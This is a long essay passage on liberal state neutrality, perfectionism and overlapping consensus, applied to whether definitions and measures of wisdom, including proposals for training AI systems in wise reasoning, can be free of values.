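Defenders often present neutrality as an extension of religious toleration. Most people in liberal societies agree that a government shouldn't decide which religion is true. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted the same restraint about every view of how to live, and *Justice and human good* quotes his demand that government policies "be neutral on the question of the good life". On this view, a city council could keep a clinic open because people need treatment whatever they want from life, but not because a healthy life is better than an adventurous one.

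Charles Larmore bases his argument for state neutrality on respect for persons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). People can think and act on reasons, so the state respects them only if it can justify its use of force to everyone, including those who don't support it. A Muslim has no reason to accept a law whose only defence is that the Pope approves of it, but she can accept a speed limit that prevents deaths. Larmore concludes that when citizens make laws, they should set aside their controversial views of the good and argue from common ground.

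The liberal philosopher John Rawls argues that careful people with the same evidence reach different religious and moral outlooks, which he calls *comprehensive doctrines*, and that they will continue to do so in a free society. Since state power belongs equally to all citizens, he concludes, no group has the right to use it to impose its doctrine on the rest.

None of these arguments assumes that all ways of life are equally good. A Catholic can be sure that atheists are wrong and still oppose a law that fines them.

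### Four tests of a policy

In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2012) sets out three familiar kinds of neutrality and adds one of his own. A policy has *neutrality of effects* if it doesn't leave one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, either in winning followers or in being easy to live by. It has *neutrality of aim* if the state doesn't adopt it to make one conception more successful. It has *neutrality of justification* if the basic reason for it doesn't include a judgement that one conception is better than another.

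Patten adds *neutrality of treatment*, which requires the state to accommodate rival conceptions equally. This concerns what the state gives or takes away, not what happens afterwards. It is like a philanthropist giving two charities the same sum, rather than whatever sums would make them equally successful.

The table applies the four tests to some policies, most of them based on Patten's examples.

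| Policy | Effects | Aim | Justification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the majority's church official, because its members will then trust the state more | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Help one church to grow, because a larger church would keep the peace | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| For revenue, tax the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in another at 25 | Passes if neither loses followers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
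| Open a public field to every team sport in a town with many softball players and few cricketers | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An official church is an obvious departure from neutrality, yet it passes the tests of aim and justification if officials set it up to gain trust. Patten thinks these tests are too permissive. The test of effects is too strict, because almost every policy fails it. Religious freedom, for example, makes it harder for an unappealing sect to survive if it used to forbid its members to leave. Patten's own test explains why the official church is unfair and the sports field isn't, even if the cricketers never find enough players for a match.

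People can still disagree about what counts as equal treatment. A school that closes on Sundays applies one rule to all its pupils, but Jewish parents might say that equal treatment means letting each family keep its own day of rest.

### The values behind neutrality

Neutrality was popular among liberal philosophers in the 1970s and 1980s and then lost support. Richard Arneson gave his critical essay *Liberal neutrality on the good* the subtitle "An autopsy".

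A common objection to state neutrality is that it rests on values not everyone shares. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Larmore's version of this objection to John Stuart Mill. Mill's principles about when society may interfere with people are neutral between ways of life, but he defends them by appealing to the value of individuality, which someone who prizes obedience or tradition could reasonably reject. Larmore and Rawls therefore try to defend neutrality without appealing to individuality.

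Larmore's alternative, respect for persons, is also a value, and people who accept it can disagree about what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two interpretations. On the first, the state respects people by appealing to their reason, so it may tell them their way of life is mistaken if it explains why. The second, which is the only one that gives much support to neutrality, also requires the state to avoid disparaging convictions that people have reached reasonably and that are central to who they are.

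Rawls concedes a good deal to this objection. He calls a theory *procedurally neutral* if its defenders can justify it without any moral values, or using only values such as impartiality and consistency. His own theory of justice isn't neutral in this sense, because it starts from the moral ideas that society should be a fair system of cooperation and that citizens are free and equal. He also regards neutrality of effects as impracticable. He claims only neutrality of aim, meaning that basic institutions don't set out to favour any doctrine that justice permits.

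Even this limited claim has critics. A review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, published under the same title, compares his position with that of Stephen Douglas, the American senator who wanted the federal government to take no side on the morality of slavery. The reviewer asks how Rawls can oppose slavery without relying on a comprehensive moral view. Rawls can answer that he never intended to be neutral about slavery, because it violates citizens' free and equal status. This answer is consistent, but it depends entirely on a moral premise.

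Patten accepts such premises openly. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that people can adopt for reasons that aren't neutral. For example, the United States might try to please Sweden by staying neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway. Patten supports state neutrality because he thinks everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by the conception of the good they actually hold. The state therefore owes no neutrality to people who would deny others that opportunity. The father who teaches his sons to harass their neighbours can't consistently demand respect for his way of life while refusing to respect theirs.

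### Whether the state should promote good lives

*Perfectionists* object to neutrality for a different reason: they hold that some lives are better than others and that the state may help people lead the better ones. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, credits Raz with combining this view with liberalism, which philosophers had usually seen as its opponent. Raz valued autonomy but thought people could exercise it only if they had worthwhile options. He warned that strict neutrality might endanger cherished parts of a culture that need public support.

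Wall argues that neutralists value agreement too highly compared with other goods. George Sher, another perfectionist, argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable cooperation or for preventing abuses of power.

Patten objects on grounds of fairness. If a council taxes everyone to build a lacrosse stadium and does nothing comparable for other pastimes, people who dislike lacrosse have to pay for other people's enjoyment. A perfectionist could say that encouraging a better way of life is different, because people who adopt it lose nothing. But some people will never adopt it, and they still have to pay. Their own way of life also becomes more expensive and less rewarding as their friends abandon it. Patten thinks this unfairness is always a reason against such a policy, but not always a decisive one. A small subsidy that saved opera from disappearing might be worth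 the slight unfairness.

The two positions on state neutrality are partly compatible. Wall has proposed a restricted principle under which a state that promotes good lives should be neutral between ideals that cannot be ranked by reason. Under this principle, a council might have to support musicians and scholars equally, while giving no support to someone whose ideal is a life of cruelty. A perfectionist about wisdom could likewise accept that there are several good ways of life and still deny that Victor's is one of them.

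### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls can't claim that his principles are free of values, so he hopes people with very different values will accept them. He calls this an *overlapping consensus*. In his main example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because she thinks faith must be free. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them because they protect autonomy or individuality. A third person has no systematic philosophy but finds that liberty usually matters more than whatever conflicts with it. All three accept the principles as right, not merely as convenient.

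Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it became strong enough. People have an overlapping consensus only if they would keep supporting their shared principles after their own group became dominant.

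The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire doubted that agreement could go so far. He thought people with rival moralities could agree on fair procedures, such as hearing both sides, but would still dispute whether the results were fair. A commentary on this objection, also titled *Political Liberalism*, replies that if moral disagreement leaves room for consensus on procedures, it leaves room for consensus on substance too. The argument is conditional, so it doesn't show that either consensus exists. But a religious minority can dispute the fairness of both a procedure and its outcome, so people who agree on a procedure must already share some view of fairness.

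Supporters of a procedural definition of wisdom hope that people who can't agree on ends can at least agree on how to think, and Hampshire's position is similar. If the reply to him is right, they can't assume that agreement on ends is unattainable.

### Four ways for a definition to be neutral

Each kind of neutrality would ask something different of the researchers who write a definition of wisdom.

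| Kind of neutrality | What researchers would have to do | How far they could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Ensure that teaching people to be wise leaves every way of life as popular and as easy to follow as before | Hardly at all |
| Aim | Choose the criteria without intending to promote one way of life | Fully, though outsiders can't easily check their intentions |
| Justification | Defend each criterion without ranking ways of life | Probably for some criteria and not others |
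| Treatment | Make the same demands of people with rival convictions, and give equal credit for equally good thinking | In part, and they could test the result |

Neutrality of effects is unrealistic because people who practise considering other viewpoints will sometimes adopt one. Rawls accepts a similar effect in education. He wants the children of strict religious sects to learn that leaving their faith isn't a crime, and he grants that some may adopt a more individualistic outlook as a result. He regrets this but doesn't think it makes the lesson unjust. A teacher of wise reasoning could say the same if a pupil left her parents' church.

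The test of aim is easier to pass, but some people don't try to pass it. Sternberg designed his definition partly for schools that would encourage pupils to help others. Many religions and philosophies share that purpose, so he doesn't favour a single one, but he clearly favours some over others.

Researchers can often give a neutral justification. They might defend intellectual humility on the grounds that mistakes can spoil anyone's plans, the developer's as well as the patients'. But a neutral reason can still produce an unfair test, as the case of the official church shows. Suppose raters agreed more often about secular answers than about religious ones, and the researchers gave secular answers extra marks only to make scores more consistent. Their reason would be neutral toward religion, but devout people would score lower than secular people who reasoned equally well.

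Neutrality of treatment would rule out a scoring rule that favors religious or secular answers. Researchers could check for this bias by having trained raters score pairs of equally thoughtful answers, one religious and one secular, and comparing the scores.

Patten describes three ways a state can achieve neutral treatment, and each suggests a way to define wisdom. The state can stay out of a matter altogether, as when it separates itself from the churches. Researchers who did the same would leave ends out of the definition, and would have to call the developer's adviser wise. The state can also provide something useful to nearly everyone, as when the fire brigade protects a synagogue along with every other building. Researchers could similarly include only what almost any way of life requires. Finally, the state can support each group in its own way, for instance by building both a skateboard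 park and a swimming pool. Researchers could write separate definitions for Confucians, Christians and secular liberals, but they would then have no single account of wisdom to offer people who disagree.

Researchers could also follow Patten in starting from a value and being neutral only within its limits. A definition that required respect for other people's chance to live as they see fit would exclude the harassing father without specifying which religion or career is best. It would less clearly exclude the developer's adviser, who doesn't force a way of life on anyone and works through a lawful vote. To exclude him, they would have to require concern for other people's interests as well as respect for their freedom, and fewer people would accept that stronger requirement.

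### Whether wisdom researchers have an overlapping consensus

The common wisdom model looks at first like an overlapping consensus. Its authors accepted a shared core while keeping their own fuller theories, just as Rawls's citizens keep their religions and philosophies.

The Wisdom Task Force, however, started from what researchers already had in common, a method that Rawls rejects for justice. He warns against looking at the doctrines people already hold and drafting principles near their average, because that adjusts justice to existing opinion. He thinks a theorist should first work out a conception from the basic ideas of a democratic society and then hope that people with different doctrines can support it.

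Its members defended the common model mainly as useful, and scientists can accept a definition for that reason while they wait for a better one. That is closer to a truce than to agreement on principle. Rawls's test would be whether researchers who emphasise compassion would keep the model if they came to dominate the field. Nobody has asked them, but the disputes over the model's moral half make it doubtful that they would.

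The two cases also differ in who has to agree. Rawls wants agreement among citizens whose religions and moralities conflict. Psychologists with rival theories of wisdom can share much the same outlook on life, so their agreement on a definition is weak evidence that a monk, a trade unionist and a banker would all accept it.

Such people could probably reach an overlapping consensus on intellectual humility. A believer may value it because only God knows everything, a scientist because new evidence can overturn old theories, and a banker because overconfidence loses money. But they would disagree about how far to take it. The believer might admit that she could misread her scripture but not that the scripture could be wrong. She could then accept a definition of wisdom that required only admitting she could misread it, but not a test that gave extra marks for admitting it could be wrong.

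### When a definition acquires power

Arguments for state neutrality often depend on claims about coercion. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* presents the philosopher Gerald Gaus's argument that coercing people without justification is wrong and political power always involves coercion, so the state owes its citizens a justification for everything it does. The article defends moderate perfectionism on the grounds that its policies coerce people only indirectly, and that this coercion can be morally justified.

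A definition in a psychology journal doesn't coerce anyone, even indirectly. Ardelt can hold that wisdom requires compassionate love, and readers who disagree can use another definition. Patten also says that a government's reason to be neutral doesn't apply to individuals in the same way. A scholar who defines wisdom substantively may be mistaken, but she doesn't wrong the people who reject her values.

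A definition of wisdom can have more power when an institution adopts it. If a state school grades pupils on Sternberg's definition, or an employer rejects applicants with low wisdom scores, people who disagree with the definition can get lower grades or lose jobs. The case for neutrality therefore depends less on how a definition is worded than on who uses it and how easily others can avoid it.

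An AI company's power over people falls somewhere between a scholar's and a state's. It can't fine or imprison its users, and they can switch to a competitor, but it can reach far more people than any counsellor. If a counsellor with two hundred clients draws one in a hundred towards her own idea of a good life, she influences two people, while a system that did the same with a hundred million users would influence a million. Switching is also little protection if users don't notice the influence or if competing systems share it.

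In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply ideas about state neutrality to AI developers. They cite studies in which politically biased systems influenced users' opinions and decisions, which supports treating a developer as more than a private speaker. But they don't argue at length that principles for states carry over to companies, and they acknowledge counterarguments, such as that companies have a right to free speech and that users often prefer systems that agree with them.

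Fisher and colleagues think complete neutrality is impossible because the idea of neutrality itself favours tolerance and civility, moderate views are political positions too, and anyone who does nothing helps the stronger side. They still want developers to come closer to it, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight techniques. The table applies six of them to the case of a resident who asks an AI system whether the council should close the clinic.

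| Technique | What the system would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The resident gets no help |
| Avoidance | Give related facts, such as the clinic's attendance | She may be confused, or take the facts as a hint |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | The answer is long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Answer and describe the answer's bias | The bias may still influence her |
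| Uniform neutrality | Give much the same answer whatever it knows about her | She has less control over what she gets |
| Reflective neutrality | Answer with a bias that matches her own | It doesn't treat all viewpoints impartially |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five, and only uniform neutrality does well on four. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Uniform neutrality is also weaker than it sounds, because a system that told every user to close the clinic would satisfy its formal definition.

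The remaining two techniques, describing a system's bias openly and having many systems with different biases, apply to whole systems and may suit a definition of wisdom better. A company could say that its definition of wisdom includes concern for everyone affected by a decision, while a competitor used a different definition. The first company could then reject a system that reasons like the developer's adviser, and it would not have to pretend to be neutral. Its description would be accurate only if it had also found the values that entered its definition unintentionally.

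## Which values the process criteria already contain

A company that wants to disclose the values in its definition of wisdom must first identify them. Sternberg's common good is easy to spot, but criteria that seem to concern only how a person thinks may also contain values. Johnson and colleagues describe three of their six strategies as primarily epistemic, or concerned with knowledge: intellectual humility, scenario flexibility and context adaptability. They say the other three, perspective seeking, viewpoint balancing and epistemic deference, have a social dimension.

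One way to look for values in a criterion is to apply it to a case and note which decisions it leaves to the person applying it. Suppose a town council must decide whether to allow a farm for ten thousand pigs just outside town.

### The criteria applied to a pig farm

*Intellectual humility* presupposes few values, unless a councillor also scores higher for doubting her moral convictions, such as her belief that cruelty is wrong. *Scenario flexibility* also presupposes few. She can imagine a flood that washes slurry into the river, or a collapse in the price of pork. But she can't imagine every outcome, so she will probably spend longest on the ones she would mind most.

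*Perspective seeking* needs a rule for whose perspective counts. The farmer and the neighbours are easy to include. Children can speak for themselves, but adults decide how seriously to take them. The pigs can't speak for themselves, and neither can the people who will drink the local groundwater in 2090 but can't yet take part. The council would have to decide that pigs count before appointing someone to represent them. Leaving them out would also be a decision about whether they count.

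A vet's report on how pigs behave in crowded sheds will affect the decision only if the councillors think the animals' suffering matters. This counts against a reply that a defender of the procedural conception could make, that the criterion requires only information, which a vet can supply. Kristjánsson and colleagues make a related point about people, that taking someone's perspective reveals how she sees things but not whether that is the appropriate way to see them.

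*Viewpoint balancing* requires deciding which interests are legitimate and how much weight each one gets. Kristjánsson and colleagues list several things that "balancing interests" could mean, each with different moral implications. The council could ask what justice requires, what suits the townspeople regardless of the effect on outsiders, what legal rights each party has, or what the farmer will offer in exchange for permission. With any of these approaches, it could truthfully claim to have balanced interests.

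Legitimacy becomes a problem if one neighbour objects to the smell and another objects because the farmer is a foreigner. Most people would give the second objection no weight, but nothing in the instruction to balance viewpoints justifies ignoring it. Researchers' examples can hide this difficulty. Grossmann and Brienza discuss a woman whose husband shows political news clips to visiting friends, although she has asked him to stop. They suggest looking for a balance between his interests and the friends', and note that wise reasoning doesn't necessarily favour a single solution. This is good advice because a taste for political clips is harmless. If the husband were recruiting his friends to drive a family out of the neighbourhood, his wife shouldn't look for a balance.

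Johnson and colleagues ask whether an AI system should increase average human well-being, increase its total, or care for the whole biosphere. They propose aligning systems with reasoning strategies instead of values, but a system that balances viewpoints must still answer a very similar question before it can weight them.

*Epistemic deference* requires a way to identify experts. Johnson and colleagues mention two cues that even young children learn to use, whether a source has been accurate before and whether it has a conflict of interest. These cues work well for judging a hydrologist who has predicted groundwater levels for twenty years, but nobody has a comparable record of correct predictions about whether cheap meat justifies the suffering of pigs. A councillor might defer to a bishop, a philosopher or nobody on that question, and her choice would partly reflect her own moral outlook.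 Culture also affects whom people trust. Johnson and colleagues cite deference to elders as a rule of thumb that one generation passes to the next, and someone raised with that rule will trust different people from someone raised to trust scientists.

*Context adaptability* requires judging which features of a situation matter. The farm resembles a factory in its noise, traffic and jobs, but it also resembles a kennel because it would house animals that can suffer. A councillor who would refuse permission for a shed of ten thousand dogs has to decide whether the difference between dogs and pigs matters, and knowing more about the two species will settle only part of that question.

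### An abolitionist who will not compromise

An American newspaper editor in the 1840s campaigns against slavery. He refuses a politician's compromise that would free children born from the next year on and leave everyone else enslaved for life. He grew up among slaveholders and understands their debts and fears, and he admits he can't predict what emancipation would do to the price of cotton. But he gives the slaveholders' interest in owning people no weight.

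He would lose points under a strict reading of viewpoint balancing, because he recognises the slaveholders' interests but doesn't integrate them. He would also lose points on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which rewards a search for compromise. Ordinary ideas of wisdom are broader. Glück and Weststrate collected behaviours that people in various studies associated with wisdom, and their list includes both "seeks compromise" and "standing by one's values or goals". Some people in these studies also described it as wise to do what is morally right despite the personal sacrifice. A test that included only compromise would therefore leave out part of what people mean by wisdom.

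A defender can explain the case without adding values, for example by saying that a wise person has to consider a compromise but doesn't have to accept it, and that the editor did consider this one. This reply works for a criterion about considering options, but not for a scale that gives points for seeking a compromise.

He can also say that proper balancing favours the editor, since freedom matters far more to enslaved people than profit does to their owners. But this assumes that an enslaved woman's interests count as much as her owner's, a moral principle that defenders of slavery rejected. It also misrepresents the editor's position. If losing one's freedom counted as a loss of 1,000 points, and enslaving one person gave 2,000 others 1 point each, the total would favour slavery by 1,000 points, but the editor would still reject it.

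The defender's best reply is that the slaveholders, not the editor, reason badly. They make claims about enslaved people without listening to them and trust experts who profit from slavery, and a procedural test can count both as faults without mentioning justice. But these faults don't show that the editor was right to give the slaveholders' interests no weight, and a slaveholder could correct every fault and still not care about the people he owned.

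The procedural conception has trouble distinguishing the editor from the developer's adviser in the clinic case. The editor understands the slaveholders' interests but gives them no weight, and the adviser treats the patients' interests the same way. Both men fail a criterion that requires giving every interest some weight, and both pass one that requires only understanding. A definition that passes only the editor has to treat a patient's interest in seeing a doctor as legitimate and a slaveholder's interest in owning people as illegitimate. This is a moral judgement, although nearly everyone today would agree with it.

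A rule against causing harm can contain a similar judgement. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an AI system might have a bias toward inaction, so that it doesn't act if the action risks harm according to one of several conflicting human norms. In the editor's time, helping someone escape from slavery counted as harm under the slaveholders' norms, so an assistant that strictly followed this rule would have refused to help. Johnson and colleagues add that the system would have to regulate the bias by learning about the conflicting perspectives and avoiding overconfidence. It would still need some basis for deciding that the slaveholders' norm shouldn't prevail.

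### A believer with an absolute duty

A nurse believes that God forbids all lying. A dying patient keeps asking whether his son is coming. The son died that morning, and the family begs her to say that he is on his way, but she refuses. She asks the family what the patient already knows, consults a colleague who has known him for years, and sits with the patient and asks him to talk about his son. If he asks her directly, she will tell him the truth as gently as she can.

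She does well on most of the criteria. She seeks other perspectives, defers to someone who knows the patient better, and considers how each possible reply might affect him. She also adapts how and when she speaks to the context, but she would not lie in any context. A rater who expects every rule to have exceptions would mark her down for that, and for giving the family's wishes no weight against her duty.

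The defender has a better reply here than in the editor's case. Almost everyone excludes some options before weighing the rest, and a hospital manager who refused to consider killing an expensive patient wouldn't be scored lower for inflexibility. The defender could credit the nurse for how well she reasons about the options she is willing to consider. Humility may even support a fixed rule against lying, because people under pressure easily invent excuses for a convenient lie.

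Both explanations have problems. If any limit is acceptable, the father who teaches his sons to harass their neighbours can claim an absolute duty too. The defender must then either accept his claim or explain which duties are reasonable. The appeal to humility also misdescribes why the nurse refuses to lie. She refuses because God forbids it, and she would still refuse if her judgement were perfect.

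Psychologists have found that one of their own questionnaires may be biased against religious believers. It measures actively open-minded thinking, which includes seeking out evidence against one's own beliefs and revising them. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, studies this kind of thinking. Graph Paper Diaries' blog post *Praiseworthy Wrongness* (2019) recounts that an unusually strong correlation with religiosity worried him, especially when he realised that nobody in his laboratory was religious. The largest difference appeared on items about revising beliefs, such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Religious respondents may take "beliefs" to mean their faith, while secular respondents may think of their opinions about diet or taxes. The College Fix's *Study finds need for intellectual diversity in psychological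 sciences* reports that Stanovich wanted to publish quickly to correct the possible error.

Wording can therefore favour one outlook without anyone intending it. Believers and unbelievers might still score differently on a better questionnaire, because some religious people may really be less willing to reconsider. Researchers also don't have to treat endless flexibility as ideal. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) write that most people would be more rational if they were more reflective and flexible in their beliefs, but that neither quality should always be as high as possible. On this view the nurse could still be wise, although it doesn't specify how many fixed convictions a wise person may have.

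### What high scorers value

*Wisdom and value orientations* (Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on wisdom and values. In 2008, researchers at the University of Klagenfurt asked the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate wise people. Some nominated associates of Jörg Haider, the right-wing nationalist governor, who had just died. The researchers would never have thought of these men as wise, and wondered how far they were projecting their own values onto wisdom.

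In one of four studies, 170 adults, including 47 whom others had nominated as wise, rated how important 57 values were as guiding principles in their lives. The researchers grouped these values into ten broad ones, including universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for one's own group) and self-direction (freedom to think and choose for oneself). They compared the ratings with six measures of wisdom: the Berlin test, two interviews about difficult experiences and three questionnaires. In another study, 356 people completed a wisdom scale of 21 items from those questionnaires.

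The table shows some of the correlations. An asterisk marks those that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons.

| Value | Berlin test (84–88 people) | Ardelt's questionnaire (151–158) | Self-transcendence questionnaire (150–157) | Brief scale (356) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | −.07 | .24* | .26* | .33* |
| Benevolence | .06 | .26* | .22* | .23* |
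| Self-direction | .26 | .33* | .23* | .32* |
| Conformity | −.06 | −.25* | −.11 | −.33* |
| Security | −.15 | −.34* | −.26* | −.27* |
| Power | −.22 | −.36* | −.33* | −.14* |

Three of the six measures, including the Berlin test, did not correlate significantly with any value. The clearest links with concern for others are unsurprising, because they came from questionnaires that ask about compassion or a sense of connection with other people. Glück and colleagues point out that such measures may reflect the values of the researchers who designed them. The value survey and the wisdom questionnaires also both relied on self-report, which may have inflated the correlations.

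The Berlin test comes closest to the process criteria, and its scores were almost unrelated to universalism and benevolence. This mildly supports the procedural conception, but a sample of under 90 could easily miss a moderate correlation. People who placed more value on preserving time-honoured customs scored lower on the test (r = −.29, p = .006), which suggests a bias against tradition. This was one item out of 57, so the result may be due to chance, but it agrees with the group's earlier finding that a "progressive" thinking style predicts high scores.

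The study with the brief scale measured following traditions separately from respecting other people's. Wisdom scores were unrelated to following traditions (−.06) but tended to be higher among people who respected others' traditions more (.22). The items on respect included trying not to criticise others' religious convictions, so someone tolerant of religion could get a high wisdom score whether or not she practised one.

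Glück and colleagues don't report whether wisdom scores differ between the political left and right. A modest difference is likely on the brief scale, because right-wing participants cared more about security and conformity and less about universalism and self-direction. But even the strongest correlations in the table account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in scores, so many conservatives probably score high. None of the four studies used the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, the most widely discussed process questionnaire, so they provide no evidence on how its scores relate to values.

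People who score high on a process measure may also share a political temperament, even if they support different parties. PsyPost's *Actively open minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes findings by Stanovich on how people resist extremism, whichever party they support. Neutrality between parties is valuable in a test that people of all parties might take, but it would have helped the newspaper editor little, because many of his contemporaries considered his demand for immediate abolition extreme.

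### Neutral words for things people value

Kristjánsson and colleagues object that words such as "mature" and "adaptive" imply approval. They think the "veneer of neutrality" disappears as soon as someone asks what these words mean. For example, a psychologist might define maturity as the ability to postpone gratification, which someone who believes in seizing the day might not admire.

The names of the process criteria raise the same question, since "flexibility", "balance" and "adaptability" are all terms of praise. An observer would call the nurse steadfast or rigid for refusing to lie, depending on whether they approved of the refusal. Kristjánsson and colleagues also observe that conduct can be moral without being prosocial. Justified anger, for instance, may alienate the people who deserve it, and a test that rewarded smooth relationships would give the newspaper editor a lower score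 for that anger.

The charge is fair, but it applies to some criteria more than others. For example, admitting that one doesn't know how far the smell of a pig farm will travel is useful whatever one's goals are. Kristjánsson and colleagues also write of "mature decision-making", but they can reply that they state their moral commitments openly, as they ask other psychologists to do. A supporter of the process criteria could do the same by listing the values that each criterion requires.

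### Thin and widely shared values

A defender who offered such a list would give up the claim that the criteria are free of values, but could still distinguish values that nearly everyone holds from disputed ones. The defender's values can also be *thin*, meaning that they leave most questions about how to live unanswered. For example, the requirement that a decision-maker listen to the people affected is thin because a monk, a banker or a pig farmer could meet it, and so could someone voting either way on the farm.

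Glück and colleagues provide some evidence that people share a picture of wisdom despite having different values. They asked 187 people to complete a value survey for themselves and again as an ideally wise person would. Participants who cared less than average about benevolence thought a wise person would care much more about it than they did (a difference of 1.24 standard deviations). The same was true of universalism (0.92). If people simply projected their own values onto wisdom, those who cared little about others would have expected a wise person to care little too.

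The study of 356 people found a similar pattern across political groups. Right-wing participants put security first among their own values, but ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism highest for a wise person. Left-wing and centrist participants also put these values at or near the top. The defender can reasonably argue that a definition containing some concern for others doesn't impose the researchers' politics on everyone.

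The agreement has limits. The further left participants placed themselves, the more universalistic they imagined the wise person to be (ρ = −.36). Their political placement correlated about as strongly with their own universalism (−.37). Right-wing participants also attributed more concern for power and achievement to the wise person than other participants did. All the participants lived in German-speaking countries, and Glück and colleagues doubt that the results would hold outside the West.

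People who agree on a list of values can still disagree about what to do when those values conflict. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, the psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman claimed to have found universal support for individual virtues, but psychologists see no comparable consensus on how to settle conflicts between them. This limits the reply most for viewpoint balancing, because weighting interests is a way of settling such conflicts. The reply works better for intellectual humility, scenario flexibility and the basic duty to hear the people affected.

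Wide agreement also depends on who is asked. A researcher who surveyed only voters in a slaveholding state in the 1840s might have found broad support for the view that enslaved people's wishes didn't count. The pig farm raises the same difficulty today. The councillors could probably agree that a wise person would listen to the neighbours, but would be much less likely to agree on what she owed the pigs.

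## How wise reasoning would be trained and scored in AI systems

A councillor voting on a pig farm can decide for herself, when the vote comes, whether the pigs' interests count. A company that trains an AI system settles many such questions earlier, when its staff choose practice problems and decide which answers to reward. Johnson and colleagues describe how a company might train and test a system for wise reasoning, in enough detail to show at which points staff would make those decisions.

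The proposal is partly a response to weaknesses in current systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can sort mathematics problems by the method that solves them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step led in the right direction. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they are poor at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Most of the studies behind this assessment date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

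### Strategies and how to control them

Suppose a council official asks an AI system whether to close the clinic. The system could produce possible answers with three kinds of object-level strategy. One is a *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, such as "don't close what you can't reopen". Another is *narrative thinking*, such as building a story from what happened when a nearby town lost its clinic. The third is a *decision technology*, or formal procedure, such as adding up costs and benefits.

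Johnson and colleagues see value in heuristics. In unfamiliar situations, a simple rule sometimes beats a full analysis, because the analysis may fit chance patterns in past cases that won't recur. But a calculation might favour closing the clinic while a rule of thumb opposes it, so the system also needs metacognitive strategies to manage its other strategies. The table applies Johnson and colleagues' three control tasks to the clinic.

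| Control task | What the system might do | What someone must already have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking inputs | Ask how many patients have no car | Whose circumstances are relevant |
| Resolving conflicts | Prefer the rule of thumb because past attendance forecasts were poor | What makes one strategy better than another |
| Monitoring outcomes | Reject a calculation that counts a patient's death as a saving | Which results are unacceptable |

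Some of these decisions need few values. Anyone can check the forecasts against later attendance figures, whatever they think of the clinic. Monitoring outcomes requires more value judgement. A calculation that included only the council's spending would count a patient's death as a saving, and the system can recognise this as absurd only if it treats lives as mattering more than the budget. Nearly everyone agrees that they do. But officials would disagree about whether it is absurd to spend £400 per visit to keep a small clinic open, and a system that checks its results has to decide which ones count as absurd.

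### The "right" strategies

Johnson and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the right strategies "rather than the 'right' values". They put quotation marks around "right" only for values, as if the right strategies were less open to dispute.

Their own examples make this doubtful. They suggest that Willa, whose children are quarrelling about money, may have used the heuristic "prioritize family relationships". By their definition this is an object-level strategy, but it is also a claim about what matters in life. A parent who thinks each child should get exactly what they are owed would reject it. A company that trained its system to use Willa's rule would be favouring her values over that parent's.

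They could reply that no company needs to choose such rules. They expect exhaustive lists of heuristics to fail, as earlier AI programs built on hand-written rules did, and would rather have systems learn from experience and other people. The company would then have less control over the rules, but it would still decide whom the system learns from and what counts as success.

The second part of the proposal concerns institutions. Governments and markets already channel people's conflicting interests, and Johnson and colleagues want AI systems to take part in such arrangements without fixing anyone's values in place. People and AI systems would keep adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If this worked, an early mistake about values could be temporary, but the company would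 still need a standard for the system it trains this year.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to reduce some measure of error in its output. Johnson and colleagues point out that this measure ignores the reasoning behind the output. A system might learn to recommend moving the clinic to a smaller building only because raters like compromises. It would often imitate the decisions of a wise person without reasoning wisely.

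One proposed remedy is to train the model in two steps. It first learns to choose the right strategy, for example by recognising when a situation calls for humility, and then to carry that strategy out. Someone has to label the examples for the first step. A labeller can safely mark a forecast of next year's attendance as a case for humility, but it is harder to label the claim that a patient's access to a doctor matters more than a developer's profit. The labeller's choice determines whether the system learns to hedge about that claim or to assert it.

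The other remedy is to ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and to reward it only when the combination is correct. This directly addresses the problem of good answers reached for bad reasons. A system that recommended the smaller building after consulting the patients might be rewarded, but one that made the same recommendation after consulting only the developer would not.

However, it requires a correct answer, and Johnson and colleagues presented wisdom as a way of handling problems that analysis can't solve. A system that reasoned well about the clinic could recommend closing it and spending the money on better care elsewhere. If the answer key accepts only the smaller building, this system gets no credit, although a purely procedural definition gives no reason to mark it down. The key could accept several answers, but then its author has to decide which ones are defensible.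 Trainers could avoid this by using only problems whose answers can be checked later, such as forecasts, but those leave out most of the value conflicts for which people need wisdom.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that trainers could compare a model's behavior with what a wise human would do, or judge whether its explanations are acceptable. The first standard depends on who chooses the wise human, and the Klagenfurt researchers would not have chosen some of the people the public nominated. The second depends on who has to accept the explanation, since a developer and patients may not accept the same one.

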